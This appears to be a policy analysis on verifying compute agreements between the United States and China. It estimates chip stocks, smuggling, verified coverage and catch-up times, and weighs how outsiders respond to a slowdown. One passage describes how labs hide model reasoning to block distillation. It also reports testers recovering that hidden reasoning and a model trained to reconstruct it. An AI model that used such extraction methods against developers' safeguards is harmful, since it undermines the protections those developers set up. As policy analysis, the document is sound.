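In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group methods for verification between the two leading AI powers into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They are cautious about how soon any of these methods will be practical.

| Study | Usable now or soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip security, network taps and sensors, all of which a state could probably still get around |
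| Harack and colleagues | Checks on jointly funded projects; confidential computing on some chips; external devices, perhaps within months | Rules on data-centre computing, which could become verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Ansari | Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring | Operation counters built into chips: 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |
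| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips and shutting down known sites | Finding small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Shih and colleagues | Varies by method | Research, testing, and work with authorities and industry |

The sharpest disagreement is about existing chips. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could quickly cover an important part of the world's AI compute, though they want more research on how well it withstands sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to break it. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Replacing insecure hardware would be slow and expensive, at about $120 billion for four million H100s.

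Whether today's hardware features are good enough probably depends on who is cheating. Ansari distinguishes companies, well-funded private groups and states, and thinks that governance hardware should reliably show signs of tampering, since no hardware can resist every attempt. Today's features may be good enough for an agreement between companies. For an agreement between governments, the RAND paper's caution is more convincing, because a state can attack its own chips in private for as long as it likes.

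The disagreement about external devices is smaller than it looks. Harack and colleagues say engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, but that many questions about using network hardware at scale remain unanswered. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements could require a device for nearly every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed.

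Koopmanschap and Barten sound more confident about known sites partly because they count a complete shutdown as a success. The other studies mostly examine whether inspectors could let permitted work continue, which is much harder. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers were still studying how to make methods such as sensors and re-computation work under real conditions. Today, v between the United States and China is close to zero for rules about what data centres compute.

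### Combining imperfect checks

Several weak checks can make a strong one. If each check catches a violation with probability p, and they fail independently, then n checks catch it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check catches half of all violations and the checks are independent, three checks together catch 87.5%, because all three miss only one violation in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Three checks that each catch half of all violations will together catch 87.5% if they succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that a satellite survey, an inspection team and a team reading power meters all work from the same list of suspected sites, and a violator has a 30% chance of keeping a site off that list. For each check still to catch half of all violations, it must catch about 71% of those at listed sites. If the checks are otherwise independent, the three together then catch about 68%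 of violations, and adding more checks based on the same list cannot raise the total above 70%. If the three checks always succeed or fail together, they catch 50%, the same as one check alone.

Inspectors should therefore combine methods with different weaknesses. If a state forges its power readings, an engineer could still report it, and a factory's shipping records could still provide evidence even if every engineer stays loyal. Baker and colleagues add that trying to defeat one check can expose a state to another, because tampering with chips requires people who might report it.

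The checks also have to address the same claim. Three methods that together catch 87.5% of violations at known data centres do not help find secret ones. If inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, a careful violator will build one rather than cheat at a known data centre.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismograph readings weren't always enough to distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other terms, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

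War on the Rocks uses the dispute to show that choosing between three and seven inspections was a political judgment, not a technical finding. Suppose seismographs recorded 40 suspicious events a year, one of which was a real test. Three random inspections would have a 7.5% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 17.5% chance. Even after a seismologist calculated those odds, a government would have to decide whether 17.5% was enough to deter cheating and worth giving foreign spies four more opportunities.

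If power monitoring wrongly flagged 3% of 1,000 compliant data centres, it would raise 30 false alarms. Seven inspections a year would cover fewer than a quarter of them. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms, so negotiators don't yet know how many inspections to ask for.

States demand more certainty when they have more to lose. Harack and colleagues compare two treaties. Governments spent decades on verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A state that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power will want much more certainty than one that sees it as ordinary commerce. Washington and Beijing could therefore assign different values to v in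 the coverage formula from the same evidence.

Dong makes a similar point from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University. Dong wants mechanisms that make deception harder and more damaging to whoever attempts it, but thinks it is naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology. States would still have to agree on where to draw the red lines.

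### How dark compute limits any claim

Hidden chips put a ceiling on verified coverage, however well inspectors monitor the rest:

highest possible verified coverage = known compute ÷ (known compute + dark compute)

If inspectors know of 95 units and another 5 are hidden, perfect monitoring of the 95 gives at most 95% coverage. In practice, the inspectors don't know how many units are hidden. If they can establish only that there are no more than 20, they can safely claim at most 95 ÷ 115, or about 83%. Better intelligence can therefore raise the figure they can defend without bringing any more chips under the rules.

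Production records provide a rough limit on dark compute, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate to be on the order of a million chips. But describing a hidden cluster as a percentage of total compute can make it look less serious than it is. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is near the minimum size satellites can find, could exceed that within a week.

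Tracking new chips would gradually shrink the share of chips that are hidden. Suppose 5% of the world's chips are hidden, the total doubles every year, and every new chip enters the registry. The hidden share falls to 2.5% after one year and 1.25% after two. But if training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips can do nine times as much after two years, so the secret cluster would become more dangerous even as verified coverage rose. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do, because rules will have to apply to ever smaller clusters.

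### What a regime can do without good tools

Inspectors can follow up on an ambiguous reading without accusing a state of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks for a limited purpose, and pause the cluster until the matter is settled. Partial penalties are another option. The parties should agree on these steps in advance, because a state under suspicion has a strong incentive to delay.

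A regime can also switch off chips that it can't monitor. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming what it computes, and may take only a meter and a camera. The MIRI draft requires states to power down hardware that can't be adequately verified, and to let inspectors keep checking that it is off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort for known sites.

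Shutting down AI chips everywhere would do enormous harm, because useful AI services would stop too. It would also make cheating more rewarding. A secret cluster with 1% of the world's chips is a minor competitor while the other 99% are running, but it becomes the only AI project in the world if they are all off. A general shutdown therefore requires better intelligence about hidden chips than a milder rule does, while a temporary shutdown of one suspicious site requires much less.

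A less drastic option is to let data centres serve existing models but not train new ones. Training across many chips usually requires them to exchange very large updates, while a model answering questions sends out mostly text. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to leave the rack. Ordinary training would become impractically slow, but many customers would notice little difference.

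However, developers are learning to train with less communication. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that training across scattered sites will work almost as well as training in one place. A state could also use its monitored chips to generate training data for a secret cluster. Inspectors would therefore have to check which models are running and where the outputs go, as well as how much data leaves each rack.

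*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests starting with checks on served models and audits of new models after training, until methods for verifying training are ready. That order makes sense for rules about how states use their models. For a ban on training, an audit afterwards may come too late, so the limit on data leaving each rack would have to be in place from the start.

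Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. For AI, that could mean registering new chips and letting foreign inspectors practise at a few commercial data centres, well away from military work. The two governments could do both without first agreeing on a limit for AI development.

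## Calculating the verified share and the remainder

The coverage formula has three inputs, and public estimates exist only for w, the compute that each developer or country has. Nobody has measured c, the fraction that a future regime would reach, or v, the fraction whose use outsiders could confirm. A real-world calculation therefore has to combine estimates of w with assumed values for c and v.

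### The world's stock of AI chips

The best public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company has sold from its revenue, typical prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed shipment totals that support them, and least confident in its Amazon figures. The count leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though retirements probably matter little while the stock is growing so fast.

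By the end of 2025 the five designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Fewer were running, because chips can take months to start running in a data centre after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. A group running 6 million H100-equivalents therefore has 30% of the chips sold, but half of the lower estimate of chips in operation.

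Bookkeeping errors can also be large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, inflating the world total in its ownership data by around 5%, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

No total has been published for late 2026, so this estimate is a rough extrapolation. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The stock tripled in 2025, so sales that year came to about 13 million H100-equivalents. If sales grew by the same factor in 2026, they would add about 33 million, bringing the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year. About 42 million of those would be running, allowing for a one-quarter delay.

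### Owners, users and locations

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting chips they had smuggled in or rented abroad.

Regulators of frontier AI will usually care more about who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates use by five leading developers from their disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. These are its estimates for December 2025:

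| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of an operational stock of 16 million. If the five errors are independent, the true sum probably lies between about 5.2 and 7.5 million. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business.

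The five companies' share has probably risen since. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to roughly quadruple their compute in 2026. If they did, and the other three companies' compute grew at the same rate as the world's total, the share would be about 48% by the end of the year.

A third way to divide the stock is by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves 18% for everywhere else.

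### China's chips, legal and smuggled

Estimates of China's compute differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring that to about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.7 million, because it also includes the foreign cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 figure at 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad. Because the world's stock grew a great deal in 2026, 4.6 million would be only 9% to 11% of the extrapolated total.

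ChinaTalk checked its figure by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. The result, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, was almost the same, but the match is weak confirmation. The method starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, and ChinaTalk considers that whole range plausible.

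Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the Chinese total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that someone had diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud provider Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted doubtful allegations, then scaled up the result to about 530,000 on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes known. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China's grey market by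 the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but each has a wide range. The assumed detection rate, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap fits Epoch AI's estimate of about $3 billion in smuggled chips.

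Smuggling hardly changes the world total, because Epoch AI has already counted the smuggled chips as sales to other buyers. It moves them from places a verification regime might reach to a place it probably can't.

China's own production is small by comparison. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but each is weaker than an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production, in figures quoted by David Feith for the Hudson Institute. The two estimates are compatible, since the second compares Huawei with the whole American industry. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

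### Three possible agreements

This section uses three hypothetical agreements as examples: one among the five leading American developers, one between the United States and its allies, and one between the United States and China. The table lists the inputs and labels every assumed value.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers' share of world compute | 31% | 38% | 51% | Estimated, for a stock of 20, 16 or 12 million |
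| United States' share | 72% | 72% | 72% | Estimated; no range available |
| Allies' share | 5% | 9% | 14% | Assumed |
| China's share | 10% | 10% | 10% | Estimated; no range available |
| c, fraction in scope | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| v, judged by a party at home or in an allied country | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed |
| v, judged by a rival state | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Assumed |

The low value of c is roughly the share of compute that a rule on research would cover at a company that uses half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. The values of v assume a future in which audits work. Today v is at or near zero. A rival state gets lower values because it can't rely on the other side's auditors and courts, so a US–China agreement needs a separate calculation for each government.

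| Agreement | Participation share (middle) | Verified coverage: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading US developers | 38% | 5% | 21% | 44% |
| United States and allies | 81% | 12% | 45% | 74% |
| United States and China, judged in Washington | 82% | 11% | 43% | 68% |
| United States and China, judged in Beijing | 82% | 2% | 23% | 56% |

In the middle case for the five developers, the sum is 0.38 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 21%. In Washington's calculation for the agreement with China, American compute contributes 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.7 and Chinese compute contributes 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.3, for a total of about 43%. Beijing swaps the two values of v, 0.7 and 0.3, and gets 23%. Its figure is lower because most of the chips are in the United States, where China's inspectors would be foreign.

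The low and high columns set every input to its worst or best value at once, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end. Changing one input at a time shows which has the largest effect. For the United States and its allies, raising v from 0.3 to 0.9 increases verified coverage from 19% to 58%. Varying c across its range increases coverage from 28% to 54%, and varying the allies' share increases it only from 43% to 48%. For the five developers, v again has the largest effect (9% to 28%), while c and the size of the world stock have smaller effects of similar size.

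This results partly from the assumptions, which give v the widest range. That range is justified because nobody has yet completed an audit that would show whether v can reach 0.3 or 0.9, whereas Epoch AI can estimate a developer's chips to within a factor of two.

The middle figure for the United States and its allies may be too high. It assumes that auditors could confirm as large a share of compute at thousands of cloud customers as at five large developers. If v were 0.7 for the five developers and 0.4 for everyone else in the agreement, verified coverage would drop from 45% to about 35%.

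An agreement without China could still cover some of the compute that Chinese developers use. Of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate, about 22% are in foreign data centres, and the institute expects that share to reach about 32% in 2027. A rule requiring American and allied cloud providers to identify their customers and report large workloads could cover much of this foreign share without Beijing's consent.

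### The largest pool outside

Under the middle assumptions, verified coverage is 40% with the United States alone. Adding the allies raises this by five percentage points, while adding China raises the US figure by only about two. By this measure the allies are twice as valuable as China, but few people in Washington would agree, because China has the developers most likely to catch up with the American ones.

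The verified percentage misleads because it treats all uncovered chips alike. One company with a million uncovered chips can train a frontier model, which usually can't be done when the same chips are spread across hundreds of hospitals, universities and small cloud providers. Any figure for verified coverage should therefore come with an estimate of the absolute size of the largest uncovered pool that one developer could use.

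At the end of 2025, an agreement between the United States and its allies would have left about 1.6 million H100-equivalents outside verification in China, if China had 10% of the operational stock. An agreement between the United States and China would have left out about 2.9 million, spread across the rest of the world. If the five developers had acted alone, their parent companies would have owned much of the remainder. Google operated around 4 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million. The other 2.4 million ran services such as search and advertising or served cloud customers, including Anthropic.

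A developer needs far fewer than a million chips to train a powerful model. With 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it can perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than three times California's threshold and about two-thirds of the compute behind Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. 100,000 H100s were only 0.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, or 0.6% of those in operation. On the extrapolated figures, they would be about 0.25% of the chips in operation at the end of 2026. A regime that verified 99% of the world's compute could therefore still miss a frontier-scale training run.

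The smuggled chips are only about 3% of the world's stock, but they would fill more than six clusters of 100,000 chips, or nearly three at the low end of the estimate. Nobody has shown that they are in clusters of that size. Some dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, which suggests that much of the supply is dispersed.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of the largest known Chinese AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

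Epoch AI estimated the site's electrical power by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculating how much heat it could remove. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two checks on the power estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of which wasn't yet in use. The electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. These checks support the power estimate better than the chip count, since a building can have enough power for chips that haven't been installed.

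The site's computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is about twice the one kilowatt researchers assume when estimating which clusters satellites can find. Less efficient chips make a Chinese cluster easier to spot.

Horinger also illustrates how quickly the meaning of "large" changes. According to Epoch AI, a site of 80,000 H100-equivalents held the world record in August 2024, and Colossus 1 took it the next month with 100,000. The record has since doubled every seven months.

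Horinger may not be China's largest pool. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has opened a one-gigawatt data centre at an undisclosed location, using only Chinese chips. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching that capacity would take roughly four-fifths of Huawei's 2025 output, if those chips were similar to the ones at Horinger. Z.ai's site is therefore probably far from full.

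### How long a smaller developer needs to catch up

A developer with too few chips to match the leader today may be able to do so later, because better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Suppose the leader reaches some capability with R operations, and the requirement then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is R/gᵗ. An outsider with 1/k of the leader's compute can perform R/k operations in the same time, so it reaches the capability when gᵗ = k:

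t = ln k / ln g

If an outsider has Horinger's capacity and the leader has Colossus 2's, k is about 14. The outsider then needs about 1.5 years if g is 6, or about 2.4 years if g is 3.

| Outsider's compute as a share of the leader's | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (China's share of world compute against the American share) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 7% (Horinger against Colossus 2) | 2.4 | 1.5 |
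| 1% | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Because the result depends on the logarithm of compute, each halving of an outsider's compute adds the same delay of ln 2 / ln g years, which is about 7.6 months if g is 3 and 4.6 months if g is 6. Export controls or better policing of smuggling can therefore delay outsiders by a useful amount.

The formula gives the time t that the outsider needs to reach a fixed capability, not the time to overtake a leader that keeps advancing. If the leader stopped at that capability, it could wait for time t before the outsider caught up.

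### The dispute over efficiency gains

The value of 6 comes from Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" paper. Earlier estimates, mostly based on pretraining loss, were closer to 3. The higher value also reflects training after pretraining, so it is better for a rule about what models can do. But it may include some gains that an outsider couldn't reproduce without a stronger model to learn from.

The formula may also underestimate how long an outsider would take, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. If g is 6 for a company with a million chips, it may be lower for an outsider with a fourteenth as many.

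The gap between American and Chinese models provides a rough test of the formula. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress analysis, which found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation. With k at 16, the formula gives 13 months only if g is about 13, far above either estimate.

The likely explanation is that the formula holds the outsider's chips constant, while real developers keep buying more. If the outsider's compute grows by a factor of h each year, the time becomes:

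t = ln k / (ln g + ln h)

If g is 3 and compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, overcoming a 16-fold disadvantage takes about 13 months. So the institute's result doesn't require efficiency gains of 13-fold a year. It also doesn't show whether g is 3 or 6, because a g of 6 with compute doubling each year gives the same time.

The 16-fold figure makes more sense as a comparison of the compute used for training, which is how Heffernan and ServerNews describe it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* presents it as the American advantage in AI computing power generally, but Epoch AI's national shares of 72% for the US and 10% for China imply only about a sevenfold advantage.

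Chinese models trail American models by six to seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones. The benefit of following would shrink if the leaders slowed down.

Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. This decline is not a measure of g, because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and smaller models, and because it concerns using a model rather than training one.

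### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that efficiency gains reach the outsider, whether through publication, hiring, theft or its own research. If only half of each year's gain (measured in doublings) reached it, the outsider at Horinger's scale would need about 3 years to catch up instead of 1.5 at g = 6, and about 4.8 instead of 2.4 at g = 3. If no gains reached it, it would never catch up without more chips.

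The basic formula also assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is wrong for Horinger. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. That is growth of about 1.45 times a year, which shortens the catch-up time from 2.4 to about 1.8 years at g = 3 and from 1.5 to about 1.2 years at g = 6.

The leader and the outsider are assumed to devote the same fraction of their compute to the decisive training run. But an outsider that copied known methods could skip most of the leader's experiments and concentrate its chips on one run. If it devoted three times the leader's fraction, k would fall from about 14 to under 5, and the outsider would need only about 0.9 years at g = 6 or 1.4 years at g = 3.

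Chip quality, by contrast, could slow the outsider, because Huawei's chips may achieve a smaller share of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's. If they did half as much useful work per unit of rated speed, k would double and the outsider would need another five to eight months. The formula also leaves out shortages of data and skilled researchers, which would slow an outsider further.

Negotiators can also use the formula in reverse to decide how large an uncovered pool they can accept. To have two years before an outsider matches today's leader, they need k to be at least g², which is 9 if g is 3 and 36 if g is 6. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the largest uncovered developer could have about 190,000 if g is 3, but only about 48,000 if g is 6. Horinger has 81,000, which is below the first limit but well above the second.

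## How partial coverage changes the incentives of developers outside

The catch-up formula based on chips and efficiency gains assumes an outsider's effort is fixed, but a rule that slows the leading developers can change that effort. The slowdown gives outsiders more to gain from continued effort, while leaving them fewer new models and methods to copy. Which effect is stronger depends partly on why a developer is outside the rule.

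### Outside by place, size or choice

Chinese developers are outside an American law because of where they are. They are months behind and short of chips, and presumably already train the best models their hardware allows. A bigger prize would give them more reason to speed up but no more chips, so they have limited room to do so.

A small American developer below a legal threshold can rent chips from the same cloud providers as the covered companies, hire their staff and approach the same investors. But its exemption lasts only while it stays small, so it may hurry while the lighter rules apply, or hold its revenue just below a limit such as SB 53's $500 million.

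A frontier company that refuses to join a voluntary accord can respond fastest, because it already has the chips, the staff and a model near the frontier. The AI Futures Project warns that one such company could lead all the others to resume racing. It also describes how voluntary restraint might grow in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where in any single round each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If everyone trusts the same risk assessments, each company can respond to a rival's restraint with a little more of its own.

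### What an outsider stands to gain

The biggest potential gain for a developer outside coverage is taking the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", which Anthropic considered an enormous incentive to defect quietly.

Customers may also switch developers, depending on what the rule restricts. If covered companies have to hold back new models, outsiders have more time to offer something comparable. If covered companies have to shift chips from research to serving customers, they can serve more people or charge less, and outsiders may lose business.

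Even a small shift in customer spending would matter to Chinese developers. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If customers moved a tenth of their spending from the two American companies to those six, their revenue would roughly double. But ChinaTalk doubts that the lost American revenue would necessarily go to Chinese labs. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which attracts businesses that want to run a model on their own hardware, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* explains. Those businesses don't have to pay the developer.

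Researchers are unlikely to change countries in large numbers during a short slowdown. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions six years later. Leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what their American rivals do and have fewer chips for experiments. Moving between companies in the same country is much easier. A researcher at a covered company that has cut back their experiments could join an exempt start-up in the same city. Money can also move quickly. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, relays a report that the model's developer planned a stock-market listing within six months of the model's success.

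An outsider also avoids limits that could greatly reduce a covered company's capabilities research. Suppose a covered company cuts this research from 66% of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, to the 5% left over in the AI Futures Project's proposal. If the company has 16 times an outsider's compute, and the outsider still devotes 66% to capabilities research, the company's advantage in research compute drops from 16-fold to about 1.2-fold. With a cap of 20%, the company would still have nearly five times the outsider's research compute.

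### What an outsider loses

Followers progress partly by using what leaders have already done. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Followers can distil leaders' models, adopt methods that leaders have shown to work, buy specialised training data after the price has fallen, learn about techniques from blogs and at parties, or steal models.

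Distillation saves followers work at several stages of training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so protecting the weights from theft doesn't prevent it. American hardware generates the training data, which leaves Chinese developers' scarce chips free for other work. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

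American companies are trying to close this channel. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers in China still provide access to Claude, and some sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because a customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

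A slower frontier would reduce spillovers gradually. If American companies stopped training tomorrow, followers could keep learning from the models already on sale until they approached the leaders' level. They would then have to find the next improvements themselves.

ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held back each finished model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. But spies could still steal an unreleased model, so a rule that delays release protects a lead only if the company can protect the weights.

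Penalties could also cut an outsider off from chips or markets. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could widen China's lag to nine months.

Finally, some outsiders race mainly because they fear being beaten, and they have less to fear from a slower rival. China may not be trying to reach the frontier first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production and accepts some lag in its models in the meantime. A country with that plan has less reason to speed up suddenly in response to an American slowdown, although its leaders could change the plan if they saw a chance to take the lead.

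### How long a lead lasts

One can measure capability in months of progress at the leaders' normal pace. A follower six months behind then has what the leaders had six months ago. If the leaders advance at pace r under a rule and the follower advances at pace f:

months to catch up = lead ÷ (f − r)

If the leaders halt (r = 0), a follower that continues at full pace (f = 1) closes a six-month gap in six months.

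The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Taking the midpoint of that range, China would cover six months of progress in twelve, averaging half the normal pace.

If the leaders slow down without stopping, some spillovers continue. Let a be the follower's pace without any help, and suppose that spillovers shrink in proportion to the leaders' pace:

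f = a + (1 − a) × r

When the leaders run at full pace, the follower's pace, f, is 1 and the gap stays the same. When they halt, f falls to a. If a is 0.5 and the leaders run at half pace, f is 0.75, so the follower gains a quarter of a month each month and catches up in 24 months.

| Leaders' pace | Follower's pace | Months to catch up | Leaders' progress meanwhile (months at normal pace) | Delay gained (months) |
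|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 48 | 36 | 12 |

The total delay is the same in every row because it equals the lead divided by a. The leaders can delay by twelve months before the follower catches them, whether they take the delay all at once or spread it over four years. Each month of delay shortens their lead by half a month, so they could delay by eight months and still keep a two-month lead.

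Amodei, whom Qian quotes, argues that pacing among democracies can last only as long as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals. In this model, that is true if the follower needs no help from the leaders. If the follower can advance at only half pace on its own, the leaders can delay for twice as long as their lead before the follower catches up.

ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting provides a rough check on the AI Futures Project's figure. A developer that far behind on the same path would catch up 13 to 14 months after a halt, which is close to that figure. Both estimates depend on judgments about how much distillation helps. Evidence on that is scarce, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

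In the model, defences against distillation could double the leaders' visible lead without letting them delay any longer. Suppose the defences eventually widened that lead from 6.5 months to 13. The follower would by then be advancing without help, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month instead of half a month, and the leaders could still delay for only 13 months. The defences would allow a longer delay only to the extent that followers could otherwise keep learning from existing models during a halt. Followers likely could for a while, so blocking distillation should still help, but by less than the longer lead suggests.

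### How uncertain the lead and the pace are

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains one reason why estimates of the US lead vary. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have the same score, so the estimated lag depends on whether you compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it or below it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's scores and measure the lag between the two trend lines.

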